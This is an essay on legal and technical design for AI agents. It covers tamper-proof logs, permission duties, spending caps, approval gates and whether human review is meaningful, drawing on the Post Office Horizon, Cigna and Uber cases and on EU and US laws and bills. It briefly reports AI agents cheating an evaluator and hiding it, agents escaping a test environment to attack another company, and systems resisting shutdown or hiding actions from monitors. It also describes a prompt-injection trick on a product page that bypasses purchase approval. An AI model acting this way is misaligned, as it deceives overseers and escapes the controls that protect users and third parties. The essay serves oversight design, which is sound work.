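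A legislature could make engineers' recommendations mandatory. For example, it could forbid a deployer to take a consequential action at another agent's request unless the request identifies the person behind it and includes that person's original instruction about that action. Limiting the disclosure to that instruction protects the person's privacy. A loan applicant may have told her agent the highest interest rate she would accept, which the lender should not see.

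### The Horizon cases

From 1999, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch operators and staff for theft and fraud because its accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing. Faults in Horizon had produced false evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Flinders's *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* reports that the government set out to overturn about 900 convictions by legislation in 2024.

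The rules of evidence helped the Post Office. Under a 1984 statute, a prosecutor who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer had worked properly or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, a change the Post Office had argued for. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the justice minister summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

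A defendant who shows that the software may have been faulty shifts the burden back to the prosecution, and according to Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, the threshold for this is low in principle. But the Post Office knew of bugs that branch staff could not see, and it did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) adds that such a challenge is often hopeless, particularly against a large institution that runs the system. Horizon kept its reputation for reliability until a group of branch operators won a civil case in 2019, and the courts overturned the first convictions two years later.

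A hash chain would not have protected anyone from a shortfall that Horizon miscalculated before recording it. It might even have made things worse, because a prosecutor could have truthfully told the jury that nobody had altered the figures.

Paul Marshall argues, according to Solicitors Journal, that the repeal rested on the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them. Both beliefs are even less plausible for an AI agent. Nobody typed the stranger's debt into the loan application, and the lender's staff could not see that anything was wrong.

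Attempts to remove the presumption have so far failed. The government asked for evidence on it in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it through the Victims and Courts Bill. Her clause would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew the clause after talks with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, another supporter, had the impression that the minister wanted to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Arbuthnot said this would leave the presumption in place.

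Those rules may not be able to do much about the presumption. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, and the presumption about computers also comes from the common law. In the same Lords debate, on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how people could argue their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence against them. New rules could still make the presumption easier to challenge, for example by requiring early disclosure of known faults, which would give people at least part of that access.

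The government's plans for the scope of any reform would also be hard to apply to AI logs. It wants to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and exclude evidence that a device merely captures, such as emails and photographs. The lending agent's log contains both. The copy of the refusal email is captured, the score of 4 is generated, and the entry "addresses compared" could be classed as either. A legislature that adopts this distinction should treat the whole log of an AI system as generated evidence. Chakrabarti's clause would work better, because the time of an email would be admitted unchallenged and the lender would have to defend only the disputed entries.

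### When one side holds the crash data

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) concerned who or what caused a fatal crash in the Florida Keys, and led to a $243 million verdict against Tesla, which has appealed. The dead woman's estate and her boyfriend argue that the driver had been misled about the safety of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, on the grounds that the driver's recklessness had caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

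In a dispute like this, both sides need to know what the car detected in the last few seconds and what the driver did. A manufacturer that designs the recorder and receives its data may hold the only readable copy, so the victims have to ask their opponent for it. A hash chain doesn't help them much if the manufacturer says it has no data. The car should therefore keep a copy that an independent investigator can read without the manufacturer's help. It should also send a hash of the recording to an outside body as soon as it detects a collision, which would make it hard for the manufacturer to claim later that the recording had never existed.

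### Who must not be able to write to the log

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI between May and July 2026 cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The agent is therefore the first party to keep away from the log. A separate recorder should record the agent's requests and their results as they occur.

The same applies to anyone whose conduct the log may reveal. An officer who approved a refusal in four seconds should not be able to change the recorded time, and neither should her manager. The provider also has an interest in altering the log, because it may show that the provider's software confused two people with the same name. When an entry is wrong, the lender should add a correction and leave the original in place.

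Whoever runs the servers can probably access everything on them, so the lender should at least give that job to staff who do not run the lending agent. The outside hash is the safeguard against tampering by those staff.

The paragraph below would fit into the logging clause after the list of fields. Its last part responds to Horizon.

> **Integrity.** (a) The AI system and anyone whose conduct the log records must be unable to change or delete entries. Corrections must be new entries.
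>
> (b) A recorder that the AI system cannot control must number and record each consequential action before it takes effect.
>
> (c) At least once an hour, the deployer must deposit a hash of all entries so far with a body independent of the deployer and the provider.
>
> (d) Proof that an entry is unchanged does not prove that it is correct. Anyone who relies on the log against a person must disclose the known faults of the system that produced it and give that person a reasonable opportunity to test it.

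## Writing the duty to ask permission

The log entry for the refused loan lists "None" under people involved. A duty to ask permission would have required a named person to approve the refusal before it was sent. The drafter must still decide how many refusals one person may approve at once, what that person must see first, and what the agent should do when no one is available to answer, such as at 02:13.

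### Four forms of permission

The law can require one person, or two, to approve each action. It can accept a standing mandate, in which someone permits a class of actions in advance, within stated limits, and can withdraw that permission. Or it can reserve a decision for people, so that software may only help prepare it.

| Form | In the loan case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act | An officer releases every refusal | A lot of routine work for the officer |
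| Standing mandate | The head of lending lets the agent refuse anyone who scores below 5, provided it has compared the address on every debt | Nobody looks at a case that falls within the limits |
| Approval by two people | Two officers check every refusal separately | Twice the work |
| Reserved decision | An officer decides, and the agent only collects the file | Slow, and the officer may copy the software's recommendation |

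This applicant's case would have fallen outside the standing mandate in the table, because the agent never compared the address on one of her debts. It would have gone to an officer with few other cases to read. But the mandate would protect her only if its writer had thought to include the address check. An officer who approves each refusal has at least a chance of noticing a mistake that nobody foresaw.

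A law can combine these forms of permission. A lender might use a mandate for routine loan refusals, require one officer's approval for any decision outside the mandate, and require two officers' approval for the largest loans.

### What Article 14 requires instead of approval

Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about people's ability to intervene. Paragraph 4, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

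- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

A lending agent could satisfy all five points and still refuse an applicant at night with nobody watching. An officer could find the refusal the next morning and reverse it, which is all that the fourth point requires. That delay may be tolerable for a loan, but if the agent had sent 15,000 euros to a fraudster, the officer would be too late to stop the payment.

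A regulator could argue that Article 14 sometimes requires prior approval, because oversight must be effective and, under paragraph 3, commensurate with the system's risks and autonomy. If a payment cannot be reversed, only a check beforehand is effective. The provider would reply that paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do and does not mention approval. The provider's argument is probably stronger, so a legislator who wants prior approval should require it explicitly.

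As with logging, a provider can make approval compulsory through its instruction manual, because paragraph 3 lets the provider identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out.

Paragraph 5 requires prior approval, but only for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. This makes the word "separately" important, because an officer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree.

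The paragraph makes a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the second check is not required if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the safeguard where people need it most.

### Decisions reserved to people

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision.

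In practice this is closer to approval of each act. The software may still pick out the employee and recommend dismissal, as long as a person then confirms the recommendation. But if the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

The reviewer may use either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, work product or interviews with witnesses, so she can skip the data entirely. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer for packing too few items, but his scanner was broken for two weeks. A reviewer who reads only an old evaluation that describes him as slow may confirm the dismissal without seeing the faulty data. A drafter should require the reviewer to check the underlying data and also let her use other evidence.

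The statute does not define "primarily relies", so an employer may try to avoid both the corroboration and the accompanying written notice by describing the score as one factor among several. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the notice must tell the employee that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated its output, and whom to contact. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, which would also have covered independent contractors and decisions such as hiring and promotion.

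The EU Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) comes closer to reserving a decision for a human. It covers people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, even if they are self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law, which will then bind the platforms.

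The reference to equally harmful decisions matters because a platform can get rid of a rider without closing his account. If its software stops offering him deliveries, he still loses his income. An employer in California could argue that giving someone no shifts is neither discipline nor termination.

Neither law fully settles how much a person must contribute for a decision to count as hers. A manager who clicks "confirm" on forty recommended suspensions has arguably made forty decisions, however little she thought about them.

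### What the AI AGENT Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Warner released on 29 June, would give consumers a right to use agents on online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the U.S. Senate record shows that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

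The draft's permission duty covers much more than Article 14(5), since it applies to shopping, posts, account settings and other dealings on a platform. But it requires much less of the person who gives permission. The user must expressly authorise the agent to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". This is a standing mandate, and the draft never requires the agent to get approval for an individual act. A user who lets an agent manage her shopping would not have to give any further permission, whether it then buys batteries or a car.

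The draft does not specify how narrow the scope must be, and it sets no spending limit or expiry date. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would administer the law, could define the authorised scope of access for particular commercial settings. It might, for example, require approval of bank transfers, but it would not have to, and a later commission could reverse the requirement.

A user could also create an approval duty herself. The agent may not act inconsistently with her "directions or reasonable expectations", so if she tells it to ask before spending more than 100 euros, it would breach its duty by spending 150 euros without asking. Without such an instruction, she would have to argue that she reasonably expected the agent to ask. The agent must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, who would probably check with a friend before booking an expensive hotel for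 that friend.

These standards leave plenty of room for dispute. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. Goodman adds that it may be hard to tell whether an agent made an honest mistake about what a user wanted or favoured its own provider. A spending limit would prevent many of these disputes.

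**Handing the job to another agent.** The draft is much stricter about delegation. An agent may not pass on its authority without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and the recipient owes the user the same duties. So the loan applicant's agent could not have passed its authority to the comparison site's agent unless she had specifically agreed. But the rule may not cover other agents run by the same provider, because it refers to systems "operated by another entity".

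**Records and reasons.** The agent must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, except for records she has told it to delete. The text mentions only actions and does not entitle her to reasons for them, although Goodman takes the proposal to require records of why an agent acted. If an agent bought the wrong ticket, its user could see what it did but would have no right to an explanation. The proposal requires reasons only for decisions about access to platforms. A platform that turns an agent away for failing its privacy or security standards must give the agent's provider its rationale and report the basis for the denial to the FTC.

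**Withdrawal.** The FTC must ensure that users can easily revoke permission and that the platform is promptly notified when they do. But the draft only says that the platform "may" cut off an agent whose user has withdrawn consent. The platform should be required to do so, because users should not have to rely on an agent that has gone wrong to stop itself.

Contracts, terms of service and "any form of user consent" cannot remove or limit the agent's duties. This is one of the best provisions in the draft because, without it, a provider could hide a sentence in its terms that lets the agent delegate to anyone, and nearly every user would accept it unread.

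The draft places these duties on the agent itself, although software can't owe legal duties. It separately requires the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance, and it treats a pattern of violations by the agent as the provider's own. A simpler draft would require the provider to ensure that the agent always stays within its authority.

The draft sets up a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals on the harm that agents cause to businesses and the government through fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". It therefore largely defers the question of what happens when an agent exceeds its permission.

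### Where to set a threshold

A standing mandate usually needs a limit above which the agent must ask permission. Suppose a company has an agent that makes 500 purchases a day. Of these, 450 cost less than 50 euros, 45 cost between 50 and 1,000 euros, and 5 cost more. Each request for approval takes a manager three minutes.

| Agent must ask for | Requests a day | Manager's time | Most the agent can spend without asking |
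|---|---|---|---|
| Every purchase | 500 | 25 hours | Nothing |
| Purchases of 50 euros or more | 50 | 2.5 hours | Just under 22,500 euros |
| Purchases above 1,000 euros | 5 | 15 minutes | Just under 67,500 euros |

Approving every purchase would take more than three full-time managers. The choice between the other two thresholds depends on how many mistaken purchases a manager would prevent in the middle group. The lower threshold takes an extra 2 hours and 15 minutes of a manager's time a day, or 11.25 hours in a five-day week. If that time costs 40 euros an hour, the extra checks cost 450 euros a week. If the average purchase in the group costs 300 euros, the manager has to prevent at least two mistaken purchases a week to make the checks worthwhile.

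A company spending its own money can make this calculation itself, but a statute needs to set the threshold when someone else would bear the loss, such as a customer whose account the agent uses. Price is also a poor way to judge many other consequential actions, such as refusing a loan.

The table assumes that the agent does not change how it buys. Suppose it needs 60 chairs at 49 euros each. A single order costs 2,940 euros, which is above both thresholds. If the agent places 60 separate orders, each is below the lower threshold and no manager hears about them. The agent may split the order without trying to evade the thresholds, either because a shop's website accepts only one chair per order or because the agent has learned that small orders go through faster.

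The company therefore needs a cap on the total the agent can spend each day without asking. Suppose the cap is 10,000 euros and the company's 450 small purchases normally come to 9,000 euros a day. If the agent buys the chairs last, it can buy 20 of them for 980 euros before it has to ask. If it buys them first, it can buy all 60, but it will have to ask before buying some of the ordinary supplies later in the day.

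A cap for each supplier works better. With a cap of 500 euros a day, the agent would have to ask permission after buying ten chairs, whatever else it had bought. But it could still buy ten chairs a day for six days, so the company also needs a cap over a longer period. A cap of 1,000 euros per supplier over 30 days would stop the agent after 20 chairs. The company can set higher caps for suppliers it uses every day.

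The caps have to apply to all the company's agents together. Otherwise, ten agents with a limit of 10,000 euros each can spend 100,000 euros. The software that enforces the cap should also count orders still in progress, or two agents could both spend the same remaining 1,000 euros. It should also count the full amount of each commitment. A subscription at 45 euros a month falls below the lower threshold, but with a minimum term of one year it costs 540 euros.

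### What the approver must see

An approval means little if the approver does not know what she is approving. Besides the question "Refuse application 20931?", the credit officer needs to see the proposed action, the facts behind it and where they came from, any check the agent skipped, and whether the action is reversible. In the applicant's case, the request should put "address on one debt of 5,000 euros not compared" near the top, above the score.

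The agent should not write this summary by itself. If it has misunderstood its task, its summary will probably contain the same mistake. It might ask a manager to approve "office furniture for the new team" when it is about to pay 2,940 euros to an unknown supplier with no right of return. The approval software should take the amount, recipient and terms directly from the order.

Permission should cover only the action the approver saw. If the price of the chairs rises to 3,400 euros after the manager agrees, the agent has to ask again. The software can enforce this by storing a hash of the approved order and comparing it with a hash of the order the agent submits.

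### Expiry and silence

An approval can become wrong if the facts change before the agent acts. For example, an officer might approve the refusal on Monday, the credit agency might remove the stranger's debt on Wednesday, and the agent might still send the refusal on Friday. If approvals expired after 24 hours, the agent would have to check the file and ask again before sending it. A standing mandate can last longer, perhaps 90 days, but the person who renews it should first review what the agent did under the old one.

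If nobody answers a request, the agent should not act. If silence counted as consent, a deployer could meet its duty by sending requests to an inbox that nobody reads.

This default needs careful wording when the proposed action is itself a refusal. If the officer does not answer, the agent must neither refuse nor grant the loan. The applicant is left waiting and could lose the flat, just as she could if she were refused. So the deployer also needs a deadline by which a person must decide. Inaction can also be dangerous. If an agent asks to renew a patient's prescription and nobody replies, the patient may run out of medicine. For such cases, the deployer should choose a safe temporary step in advance, such as a three-day supply and a call to the doctor on duty.

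### Emergencies

An agent sometimes has to act before anyone can give it permission. If a bank's agent notices at night that a thief is emptying a customer's account, permission from an officer who starts work at eight would come too late. The law should let the agent freeze the account without asking, because an officer can lift the freeze in the morning. The agent should still need permission to close the account, since closing it is not necessary to stop the theft.

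An exception for emergencies can easily defeat the duty to ask permission, because a deployer might call every suspicious transaction an emergency. The law can limit the exception to temporary, reversible steps that the deployer has listed beforehand. The agent should alert a person immediately, and the step should end unless that person confirms it within a few hours. Even a temporary freeze on an account can hurt an innocent customer, whose rent payment may fail the next morning.

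### Withdrawal

A user who withdraws permission expects the agent to stop at once, but the shop or bank may check the agent's authority only periodically. If the checks are hourly, the agent can keep buying for up to an hour after the user withdraws permission. A law should either require a check before every consequential action or state the longest delay it allows.

The duty should also cover half-finished jobs. An agent may have booked a flight but not the hotel when the user withdraws permission. It must not book the hotel, but nobody can assume that she wants to cancel the flight, which may not be refundable. The deployer should tell her what the agent has done and what she can still cancel, and let her choose.

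### Why an instruction to the model is not enough

The easiest way to implement a permission duty is to tell the agent's language model, "Ask a manager before you spend 50 euros or more." The model will often comply, but other text also influences what it does. Davis Wright Tremaine warns of prompt injection, in which a model treats outside content as instructions from its user. A dishonest seller could write on its product page that managers have already approved all purchases, and the agent might then buy without asking.

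An approval gate is a technical barrier that holds an action back until an authorised person releases it. The proxy in Racioppi's Mandato design acts as an approval gate when it refers a request to a person. In the purchasing case, the gate, rather than the agent, would hold the company's card details. The seller's false claim might still fool the agent, but the gate would hold back any order above the limit.

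Like Racioppi's proxy, the gate works only if the agent cannot bypass it, for example by using a colleague's card saved in a browser. The AI AGENT Act would help on large platforms by having agents enter through a separate interface instead of posing as the user in her browser. The platform could then recognize the agent as such and check its authority.

Even a well-designed barrier can fail against a capable agent. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A permission check on the agent's own computer is therefore weaker than one that a bank or shop runs on its own systems, where the agent has less chance to interfere.

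### The AI Kill Switch Act as a power to stop

On 23 July, days after OpenAI's report, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that relies on stopping AI systems rather than requiring them to ask permission before acting. The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the model down entirely.

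The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that she reads the bill as aimed at the developers of the most powerful models and the first companies to build systems on them. It would not cover an ordinary lender, but some companies are already asking their AI vendors for similar controls by contract.

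The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include cases where a system interferes with its own shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, or pursues goals that its developer or operator did not intend. The response must be proportionate, so the department might have the company suspend some accounts before shutting down a whole model.

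The definition excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, so the company could have argued that the bill would not apply. The better answer is that an attack on another company's live systems is no longer part of a test, but the bill should make that explicit.

The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails and the restrictions remain. A permission duty should similarly treat silence as a refusal, so that an AI system does not act if its request goes unanswered.

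A power to stop is useful when nobody could have listed the dangerous action in advance, and it puts no burden on the thousands of harmless actions a model takes every minute. But it cannot replace permission, because the damage may be done by the time the department establishes that an incident occurred, and the department would never learn of a single refused loan.

| Law or bill | What a person must do | Status in late November 2026 |
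|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Be able to override or stop the system; no prior approval | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people confirm a biometric match, with exceptions | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Take decisions to suspend or remove a platform worker | Enacted; national laws due by 2 December 2026 |
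| California SB 947 | Corroborate discipline or dismissal that rests mainly on software | Enacted; applies from 1 July 2027 |
| AI AGENT Act | Authorise the agent once, within a scope | Proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing in advance; officials may order a shutdown after an incident | Proposed |

### Model wording

The clause below lets deployers use standing mandates, since approving every act would often be impractical. It requires two people to approve an action only if the action is serious and cannot be undone. If a legislature wants only people to make certain decisions, it should list those decisions separately and cover any other action with the same effect, as the Platform Work Directive does.

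> **1. Permission.** A deployer may let an AI system take a consequential action only if an authorised person has approved that action or a valid standing mandate covers it. If the action could cause serious harm that nobody can undo, two authorised people must each approve it without first seeing the other's answer.
>
> **2. Standing mandates.** A mandate must name the person who gave it and state which actions it permits, the limit for a single action, the total limits for one day and for 30 days, and an expiry date no more than 90 days away. The total limits apply to all AI systems acting under the mandate together. An AI system may pass on its authority only if the mandate names the recipient, who must keep to the same limits.
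>
> **3. Information.** Before approving an action, the person must see what the system will do, whom it affects, the information it relies on and the source of that information, any check it skipped, and whether anyone can reverse the action. The deployer must not rely only on the system's own description.
>
> **4. Expiry and silence.** An approval covers only the action shown and lapses after 24 hours. If nobody answers a request, the system must not take the action. The deployer must ensure that a person decides in time to avoid harm from the delay.
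>
> **5. Emergencies.** The system may take a temporary and reversible step without permission if waiting would probably cause serious harm and the deployer has listed that step in advance. It must alert an authorised person immediately. The step ends after 12 hours unless that person confirms it.
>
> **6. Withdrawal.** Anyone who has given permission may withdraw it at any time. The withdrawal must take effect before the system's next consequential action. The deployer must promptly tell that person which actions are complete and which they can still cancel.
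>
> **7. Approval gate.** The deployer must enforce this section through a technical barrier that the AI system cannot change or bypass, and not only through instructions to the system.
>
> **8. No waiver.** No contract or consent may remove or weaken these duties.

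## Testing whether human approval is a real decision

Suppose the lender adopts the permission clause, so a credit officer must approve every refusal before the agent sends it. She has 200 refusals to review in a four-hour morning, or 72 seconds for each. She clicks "approve" on all of them, including the one based on the stranger's debt. The log now has her name in the "people involved" field, and the lender can truthfully tell the applicant that an employee approved the refusal, even though she added nothing to what the agent did by itself.

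### Five conditions

EU guidelines on automated decisions already do not count this kind of approval. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that human intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person also needs information, time and the freedom to say no without suffering for it. In the loan case, saying no means stopping the agent from refusing the loan.

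| Condition | In the loan case | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The officer can open the credit file and see which checks the agent skipped | Her screen has only a score and a button |
| Competence | She knows that credit files sometimes mix up people with the same name | She can't describe a case she would stop |
| Time | She can read the file before she answers | She approves faster than anyone could read |
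| Authority | She can stop the refusal herself | A manager has to agree, and rarely does |
| No penalty | Stopping many refusals does not harm her pay or prospects | Her targets count only closed cases |

The officer needs all five. An expert with full authority is no use to the applicant if she has one second per file.

Even when all five hold, automation bias can spoil the review. The officer may accept a wrong recommendation, or she may overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. The second mistake is more likely here, since nothing prompted anyone to compare the addresses.

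### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged any mismatch. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. PXDX was a simple matching system, but people could approve an AI agent's requests in the same way.

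At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending three minutes on each would have taken her 6,050 hours, or about three years of full-time work, so telling her to be more careful would not have helped at that caseload.

Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. ProPublica's follow-up, which the campaign group PNHP reposted, describes similar pressure in cases that doctors did review individually. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Day, a Cigna doctor, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do a good job in that time, and Cigna threatened to fire her.

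Cigna called the 2023 report "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that doctors could not reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna members have since sued the company in California, and that it called their lawsuit "highly questionable".

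The point about care is fair, but patients still got the bills. One of them, a doctor, had to appeal twice over a $350 blood test before an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that human approvals are sound.

### Two employees in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether people had really taken part in Uber's decisions to close four drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. If they had not, the closures were subject to Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits solely automated decisions.

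Uber's software flagged the drivers, and Uber said that employees in Kraków then investigated each case. A lower court accepted this in 2021. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that two employees had to agree before Uber could close an account, and that the court considered this meaningful human intervention. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) write that the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the process at that stage.

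The appeal court wanted evidence of what the employees had done. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's finding that their intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the employees spoke to a driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

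The fourth driver lost on this point. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, so the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened. Uber had breached Article 22 for the other three drivers.

An interview is an imperfect test, because the employee may have already made up her mind. But it lets the driver mention something the software missed, and it leaves evidence. The ruling is most useful for its standard of proof, under which a company that relies on human review can't just produce two names on a form and has to show what its reviewers did.

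Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review, and noted that the rulings concerned only a few drivers from 2018 to 2020. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)).

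The Dutch data protection authority went further in August 2026 and fined Uber almost 825 million euros. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that worked on the case, reports that the Dutch regulator found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and plans to appeal.

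### Do reviewers correct biased advice?

Cigna's doctors had no time, and Uber could not show what its employees did. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment on people who had both the information and the authority to disagree. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

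The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay money someone had lent them. The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality.

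Each professional then made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw advice from a fair model and 477 saw advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so their oversight did not stop the generic model from discriminating. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before seeing any advice, Germans had said they preferred German applicants and Italians that they preferred Italians, and participants overrode the fair model to suit such preferences. A reviewer can therefore add bias to a fair system's decisions as well as fail to correct a biased system.

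The way participants were paid makes the result harder to interpret. They earned more if the person they chose did well, and the generic models were more accurate in the researchers' checks, at about 92% against 85%. Some participants may have noticed the discrimination and followed the advice for the money. If so, incentives would explain the result as much as inattention, and a lender's staff have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

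They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them this guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases. Neither the guidance nor the data would have helped the loan applicant much, because her problem was a factual mistake. The experiment did not test whether professionals can find factual mistakes.

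### How often users say yes to a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval.

Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The difference between the 3% rejection rate for requests and the 39% rate for plans is still interesting. Users see a plan once, when they have an opinion about what should happen next, whereas requests to run single commands interrupt them many times a day. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one, so the higher rate does not prove that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

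Anthropic also had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

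An automated check that Anthropic wanted to use instead blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner and may have been careless from the start. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and about six in seven testers let them through. Officers reviewing loan files have a harder job, because a debt that belongs to someone else looks like any other debt in the file.

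Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Some users turn off approval requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

An automated check is not a person's permission, even if it may be the safer choice for a programmer. Under the model clause in the previous section, a deployer could use one to enforce a standing mandate but could not record its decisions as human approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

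### What a careful reviewer catches

In an illustrative case, an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 50 are bad. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the bad requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the 9,950 good ones. She refuses 30 bad requests and 199 good ones, so only 30 of her 229 refusals are right, and she still approves 20 bad requests. A hurried reviewer who catches only 10% of the bad requests refuses 5 and approves 45.

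The careful reviewer approves 97.7% of the requests, slightly more than Claude Code's users do, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that someone has stopped reading the requests.

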